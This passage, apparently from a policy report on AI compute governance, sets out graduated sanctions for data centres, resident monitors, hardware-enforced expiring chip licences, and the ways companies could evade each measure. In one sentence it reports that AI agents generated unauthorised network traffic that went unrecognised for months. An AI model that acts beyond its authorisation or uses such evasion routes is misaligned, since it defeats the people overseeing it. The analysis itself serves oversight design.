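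In the earlier example, a campus with $30 billion of equipment lost $500 million of value a month, so two weeks with the power off would cost about $230 million. That is an upper limit on the hardware cost of a two-week pause. OpenAI probably lost less per chip in the August pause, because the chips could do other work. The delay to its next model may have cost it more than the hardware did, but nobody outside the company can estimate that reliably.

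These pauses suggest that a large developer could bear a short suspension of training, but they don't show that it would accept one from a regulator. OpenAI chose what to stop and when, and it decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough to start again. It was also under pressure after a public failure, so stopping may have protected its reputation. A regulator's order could come at a worse time, perhaps weeks before a competitor's launch, and the company would not decide when it ended.

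A regulator could still use the precedent. If a developer told a court that two weeks without training would ruin it, the regulator could point out that one of the largest developers had stopped for that long voluntarily. It could also copy the most useful part of OpenAI's promise, which tied the restart to better safeguards instead of a date, and have its own inspectors check those safeguards.

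## Sanctions between a fine and revocation for a data centre

A regulator would need legal power to order a pause like OpenAI's and to make the restart conditional on better safeguards. It would also need milder sanctions for poor record-keeping and harsher ones for a company that ignored the pause. Regulators have used something close to most of the seven steps in the table on banks, reactors, casinos and aircraft makers, but nobody has tried the whole series on a data centre.

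| Step | What the regulator orders | Who can make it happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fine | A payment set as a share of the group's worldwide turnover | Courts, which can seize money and property |
| 2. Resident monitor | Permanent access for outside inspectors, who can stop a short list of actions | The monitor, under the terms of the licence |
| 3. Growth freeze | No new chips and no new power supply | Chip sellers and the grid company |
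| 4. Training limit | No training run above a set size, while finished models keep serving users | Inspectors at the site, the cloud operator, or controls in the chips |
| 5. Smaller allowance | A cut in the power or computing the site may use | The grid company, or controls in the chips |
| 6. Appointed operator | Another company runs the site | A court, with the help of the site's own staff |
| 7. Transfer, then revocation | Customers leave by a fixed date, after which the licence ends | Other operators, then the grid company or the police |

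The regulator could start at any step. It might fine a company that lost track of 5,000 chips and appoint a monitor, but a forbidden training run would warrant the training limit on the first day.

### Fines and resident monitors

A threat to fine is easy to believe because customers lose nothing. But a fine set as a share of the site's own revenue could be close to zero, because the special purpose vehicle that owns the site may earn only rent, and a campus that only trains models may have no sales. Basing the fine on the whole group's worldwide turnover avoids this problem.

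For a developer with little revenue, the law could base the fine on the rental value of the computing instead. Suppose a company used 100,000 chips for 90 days on a forbidden run. At $3 an hour per chip, it could have rented them out for $648 million, so the run was probably worth at least that much to it. If the chance of detection was 50 per cent, the fine would have to be at least $1.3 billion to deter the run.

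The second step, a resident monitor, resembles a promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that access alone makes these people auditors, who can report a problem but can't stop it. The paper proposes paying the monitors from a pool to which all the laboratories contribute, so that no company pays its own inspectors. A concern would go to a named manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

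The monitor could stop only the activities on a published list: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. Customers' existing services are not on the list, so a stop would do customers little harm. Fifty monitors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about as much as a gigawatt site loses in one idle day.

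A company could avoid a monitor by moving the work to a site without one, or by negotiating a list so narrow that it never applies. It could also win the monitors over, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss them and who pays their pensions. Even an honest monitor may be slow to understand what it sees. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Outsiders would probably not have understood it sooner.

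### A year without growth

A freeze on new chips and power does not affect service to existing customers. The cost falls on the licensee and on customers waiting for the new capacity, and its size depends on the price of computing power. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimate that a gigawatt rents for about $12 billion a year at ordinary prices, and for up to $50 billion a year to buyers who need a large amount quickly. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells its models of the industry, which outsiders cannot check.

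Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, including the cost of the money invested. Its assumptions about prices and use imply that electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of that. During a freeze, a company that has not yet bought the chips avoids the full cost and loses only its profit, while a company whose chips are already in a warehouse saves only the electricity.

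| Rent for one gigawatt for a year | Loss if the company has not bought the chips | Loss if the chips are in a warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12 billion | $3.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| $50 billion | $41.5 billion | $49.4 billion |

The smallest figure is close to the $3 billion that the earlier worked example assumed for a one-year growth cap. A weaker source, ambitioncapital's investor newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*, also suggests a loss in the billions. It estimates that a year's delay takes $550 million off the value of a 100-megawatt site, or $5.5 billion per gigawatt if the loss grows in proportion.

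At the top price, a year's freeze on one gigawatt would cost about as much as losing a site. The company would then fight the freeze as hard as revocation, and the regulator would find the freeze almost as hard to impose. To keep the sanction between a fine and revocation, a regulator could freeze growth for months when capacity is scarce and for longer when it is not. AI developers could lose more than these amounts. Ontiveros and colleagues simulate revenue of over $100 billion a year from one gigawatt used to sell a leading model's answers, before subtracting the cost of developing the model.

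A freeze on grid power alone would be easy to evade. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, SpaceX put a gas-fired power plant for its Memphis computers about a kilometre away, across the state border, to avoid permitting. Between February and July 2026 the plant grew from 27 turbines (roughly 495 megawatts) to 69 (more than 1,200 megawatts). The order would therefore also have to cover chips, including rented ones, because the company could otherwise rent large numbers of them from its competitors.

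### Limiting training while users keep their service

A training limit restricts the dangerous activity without affecting users. The licensee can also reduce its losses by moving chips from research to serving paying customers, so it mostly loses time. Where the developer rents its computing, the cloud operator can enforce the limit by suspending the developer's account, which cloud companies already do routinely.

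The difficulty is telling training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes tests in which software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a site runs 1,000 large jobs a month, ten of them forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs and raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong. Inspectors could follow up 60 alarms a month, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

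The developer could also stay within the limit on paper. Ansari cites four loopholes that other researchers have identified. A developer can improve an existing model through further training that stays below the limit, or train a model on the output of a larger one. It can also enlarge a model after its first round of training, or have the model do more computation each time it answers. A regulator could deal with the first three by counting all the computing used to produce a model, including what was used for the models it came from. The fourth happens while the model is serving users, so a limit on training does not cover it.

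Splitting the work among several sites is becoming more feasible. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers across several continents, using ordinary internet connections, though these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

### What idle chips cost

The regulator can go further and reduce the power or computing the site may use. One way to estimate what this costs is Epoch AI's method, which turns the cost of equipment into a yearly charge to cover wear and the return investors expect. The charge is 24 per cent a year for servers and 13 per cent for buildings. On $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other costs, it comes to $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day.

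The result depends mostly on how long the chips stay useful. The next table starts from Epoch AI's separate estimates of the total yearly cost of a gigawatt site and subtracts the electricity costs an idle site saves.

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost of the site | Cost of one idle day | Cost of 90 idle days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $13 billion | $34 million | $3.1 billion |
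| Epoch AI's standard assumption | $8.5 billion | $22 million | $2 billion |
| 7 years | $7 billion | $18 million | $1.6 billion |

Foxconn's figures agree with the middle row. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that hardware depreciation is six times the annual power bill of $1.3 billion, or $21 million a day. The earlier estimate of $500 million a month was lower because it left out interest and the building. A more expensive site would lose more. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates from $35 billion, by the research firm Bernstein, to the $50–60 billion that Nvidia cites. At $55 billion, the daily loss rises from $25 million to $31 million.

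An operator that could have rented the site out for $12 billion a year loses about $31 million for each day it is shut down, after subtracting the electricity it saves. If the site could have rented for $50 billion a year, the loss is about $135 million a day.

A regulator can cut part of a data centre's allowance instead of revoking its licence. A cut of a quarter for 90 days would cost the owner about $490 million on the middle estimate. Unlike a fine, this cost keeps rising until the company complies, and the regulator can lift the cut in an afternoon.

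If a regulator ordered a data centre to reduce its computing, the operator might cut customers' service and keep its own research running, so the order would have to specify which work stops first. Chip upgrades would weaken a limit in megawatts more than a limit on total computing speed, but computing speed is harder to check from outside the building. A grid company can restrict a site's supply at the substation, but it cannot control turbines on the premises.

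### Replacing the operator and moving the customers

If a company defied every milder order, the regulator could ask a court to put another operator in charge, much as US law allows for a nuclear plant whose owner has lost its licence. The licensee would lose control of the site but might still receive something like rent. Customers would keep their service if the new operator was competent, but only a few companies know how to run a gigawatt site, and most of them compete with the licensee. Appointing Amazon to run Microsoft's machines, for example, would let it see Microsoft's customers and methods, so the regulator would need a neutral contractor or strict secrecy rules.

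The old operator could sabotage the handover without damaging any equipment. It could withhold passwords, end the licences for its management software, or move its best engineers to another site. It could also copy a forbidden model elsewhere while the court was considering the case. Appointing a new operator therefore works better when the violator is a landlord or cloud company than when it is a developer that has already finished its model.

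In the last step, customers move out by a fixed date and the licence ends. The licensee loses the business but can sell the chips to another licensee. Customers bear the cost of moving. An operator could drag this out by keeping one hospital as a customer and citing its needs each time the date approached. The regulator could refuse to extend the date but let the site keep running that hospital's systems, with everything else off.

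### How an expiring chip licence works

Most of these orders work only if someone at the site obeys them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) shows that a government can have the legal power to shut down a system before it has the means to do so. A South Korean law lets the heads of central agencies require an emergency shutdown of a system "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The country's newer AI law mentions that shutdown only once, in a clause that funds research into how to do it.

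An *expiring chip licence* would let a regulator limit a data centre's computing through the hardware itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a temporary password for a chip. The regulator issues a short digital message that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. The chip counts the work, and when it reaches the limit it shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains another message.

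The regulator signs each message with a private key, a secret number it never shares. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so the owner can't forge a licence. Each message also includes the chip's identity number, so the owner can't use the message on a second chip, and a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice. The meter could count calculations, energy, data moved in and out of memory, or ticks of the chip's clock. The clock is relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with.

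A regulator can reliably switch a chip off from a distance only by refusing to renew its licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. The chip can get its licence without an internet connection, because staff can carry the messages in on a drive.

The limit on chips' performance after expiry needs to be set carefully. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a research institute, under which chips would fall back to 1 per cent of their normal performance. At a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, that would leave the equivalent of 5,000 chips. At half capacity, these would take about 47 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the size at which ControlAI would require a training licence.

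Petrie and colleagues suggest a better fallback. A chip without a current licence could still run specific models that the authorities had approved in advance, with their safeguards in place. In theory this would enforce the training limit exactly, because the chips could keep serving users but could not do new training. Its serious weakness is that the authorities could not reliably withdraw an approval, and people may discover how dangerous a model is only after its release.

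### How close the technology is

No AI chip with a governance licence of this kind is on sale. Intel sells processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock. This shows that licensing a chip's abilities can work commercially, but those customers have little reason to try to break the lock. O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI hardware "nascent".

The quickest route is to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) thought that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain common security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to withstand tampering by a government, though cameras and seals might reveal it.

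*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a much stronger form of chip licensing. Designers would scatter thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each of which would control an essential function and check its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the functions beside them. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The design exists only on paper, and chipmakers would have to build it into a new generation of chips.

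Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, companies are installing chips without the controls. Those chips will make up a shrinking share of the total as they age, but they will not disappear.

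*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening security on the chip that does the computing may mean delaying or changing the whole chip, which its maker has no commercial reason to do. One expert interviewed for the paper said researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device that guards secret keys) they had got hold of. Petrie recommends such modules for guarding the regulator's keys. A thief could use those keys to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would therefore store backups in several places and require several parties to cooperate to use the keys.

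A licensed data centre is an easier case than a smuggled chip or a hostile state. The regulator knows where the chips are and can install cameras, and a company that tampered with half a million chips would need many employees to keep quiet. Firmware licences might be good enough at such a site years before hardware-based ones exist.

### From ordering a stop to declining to renew

If chip licences last seven days, a data centre stops within a week of a regulator proving a serious violation, unless an official signs a renewal. Delay then hurts the company, as it did Crown Melbourne, and the regulator doesn't need anyone at the site to cooperate.

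Officials would still be under pressure to renew, and within days ministers and hospital managers would be calling to ask for one more week. Agreeing would be quick, and the official could describe it as a delay rather than a decision. TikTok's owner repeatedly and publicly benefited from this kind of delay.

Expiry could also lose its effect if renewal became automatic. Petrie's calculations allow for about 1,000 security circuits on each chip and two licences a day for each circuit. A site with 500,000 chips would then need a billion licences a day, which only a computer could issue. The computer would renew them all by default, so an official who wanted to stop a site would have to override it, which amounts to revoking the licence.

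The law could prevent some of this by ending automatic renewal once the regulator has proved a violation. Each renewal would then need a named official's signature and published reasons, and would last no more than a week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes that regulators grant or refuse renewals according to risk and compliance. But the strongest protection is to make a refusal less disruptive. If approved models kept running at expiry, the hospitals would have little reason to call.

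A one-day licence lets a regulator stop a site quickly, but a fault in the regulator's own system could shut down every licensed site in the country by the next day. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs. A company that expects to be refused a new licence could stretch its last one by running only its most valuable work, because the meter counts work, not time. Adding a fixed expiry date would prevent this.

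### A resolution plan for a data centre

Large banks have to plan for their own failure, and a data centre operator could have to do the same before receiving a licence.

*The inventory* would list every service that runs at the site, who depends on it, how long they could manage without it and where a copy of the data is. It would separate a payment system that can't stop for an hour from an office archive that could wait a month. The developer's own research would not count as essential. Operators would be tempted to call everything essential, because each entry makes closure look worse. If they also had to pay for reserve capacity for each entry, exaggeration would cost them money. Customers would check that the operator hadn't left them out to avoid paying.

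*Reserved capacity* is the expensive part. If a tenth of a gigawatt site does essential work, keeping 100 megawatts idle elsewhere would cost about $1.2 billion a year at ordinary rents. It would be cheaper to make other licensees promise, as a condition of their licences, to release capacity they use for research in an emergency, at a price fixed in advance. Three months of 100 megawatts would cost about $300 million at the same rents, and the operator at fault would pay only if the regulator closed the site. Regulators could test the promise by moving one service for a day. The London and Singapore outages suggest some tests would fail.

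*Notice periods* should give customers enough time to find another supplier. Ontiveros and colleagues report that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google have 90-day cancellation terms, and that the company can supply large amounts of computing within three to five months. Customers with 90 days' notice might face a gap of two months. Six months' notice would cover the slowest of these deliveries and leave a month for testing. Training would stop on the first day of the notice period. Storage would stay on after the rest of the site closed so that late customers could collect their data.

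*Lenders' rights* affect who bears the loss from a sanction and who objects to it. Lenders to large projects often negotiate the right to replace a failing operator before the contracts end. A licence could give them the same right for, say, 60 days, and the regulator could approve possible replacements in advance. The violator would lose the site, and the lenders would keep a working business as security. In the earlier example, lenders who expected to lose half their money in a revocation charged an extra $135 million a year on a $27 billion loan. If this arrangement cut the expected loss to a fifth of the loan, the extra charge would fall to $54 million. The owners, who could have prevented the violation, would still lose their investment.

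The plan would also include the passwords, software licences and staff lists that a new manager would need. A regulator that found the plan inadequate could freeze the site's growth until the operator corrected it.

### Compensation and courts

A foreign investor who loses a $44 billion site may claim compensation under an investment treaty, an agreement in which countries promise not to seize each other's investments without payment. Such claims can succeed or force a settlement. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors early, the Swedish company Vattenfall brought a treaty claim. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to Vattenfall and three other utilities.

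Germany closed those reactors as a matter of policy, not as a penalty. A state that punishes a proven violation has a much better defence against compensation claims, unless the violation looks like a pretext. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, after finding that Russia had used tax enforcement to bankrupt it. A regulator would be safest if the licence listed the violations that lead to revocation before anyone invested, and if the owners could still sell the equipment. Sanctions between a fine and revocation carry less risk, because a company that keeps its site has smaller losses to claim.

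Courts could also suspend the order while they hear the case. When American judges decide whether to do this, they consider who is likely to win, what harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and the public interest. A company losing $22 million a day can state its harm exactly, while the regulator may only be able to estimate the danger. A six-month suspension could let the company finish the training run, which would in effect decide the case.

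A court could let the site keep serving customers while leaving the training limit in force until the trial, which is easier if the regulator issued separate orders on service and training. An expired chip licence would also help the regulator, because the company would have to ask the court to make the regulator grant a licence, and courts are generally more reluctant to order an action than to forbid one.

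### Expertise and relocation

A single regulator would depend on the companies for much of what it knew. The engineers who understand a gigawatt cluster mostly work for the companies that own one, and those companies can pay more than a government. The regulator may therefore accept the operator's account of what is safe or possible, and may eventually come to share it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that outside supervision never fully solves this problem, because somebody has to supervise the supervisor. Rotating the monitors and keeping the raw records outside the company's control would both help.

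The licensee could also move its work to a country with weaker rules. Chips are harder to move, and regulators could check their location by having a trusted server send each chip a request and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A regulator could refuse to renew the licences of chips that moved without permission. That would not stop a developer from renting other chips abroad, unless the country that made those chips attached conditions to their sale.

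### Who else could use the switch

A government that can stop a dangerous training run can use the same power against a company that annoys it. It could threaten a newspaper's AI provider before an election, or switch off another country's data centres during a trade dispute. The American order of June 2026 took two models out of service without a published test. Chip licences would make this power quicker to use and harder to resist. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one authority holding it.

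Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system could be abused and suggest sharing control among several states. If five states held keys, for example, the number of signatures needed for a renewal would make a large difference.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a site | Who could keep a violator running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Five | Any one state |
| Three | Three | Any three states |
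| Five | One | Only all five together |

If one state's signature is enough to keep a data centre running, no state can shut down another's sites out of spite, but a violator needs only one friendly state to stay open. If all five states must sign, any one of them can shut down any site. Requiring a majority is a compromise, but its value depends on the states voting independently, because three allies who vote together would control every decision.

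Letting approved models keep running after expiry would also limit the damage a hostile government could do, because it could halt a company's research but not the service its users rely on. A licensing law could also put the switch-off power under ordinary legal limits, with published reasons, a quick appeal, and automatic renewal if the regulator fails to justify a refusal within a set time. Automatic renewal would protect companies from an abusive government, but it would let a guilty company keep its licence if the regulator were slow or timid. A legislature could limit automatic renewal to companies that no regulator has found in breach.
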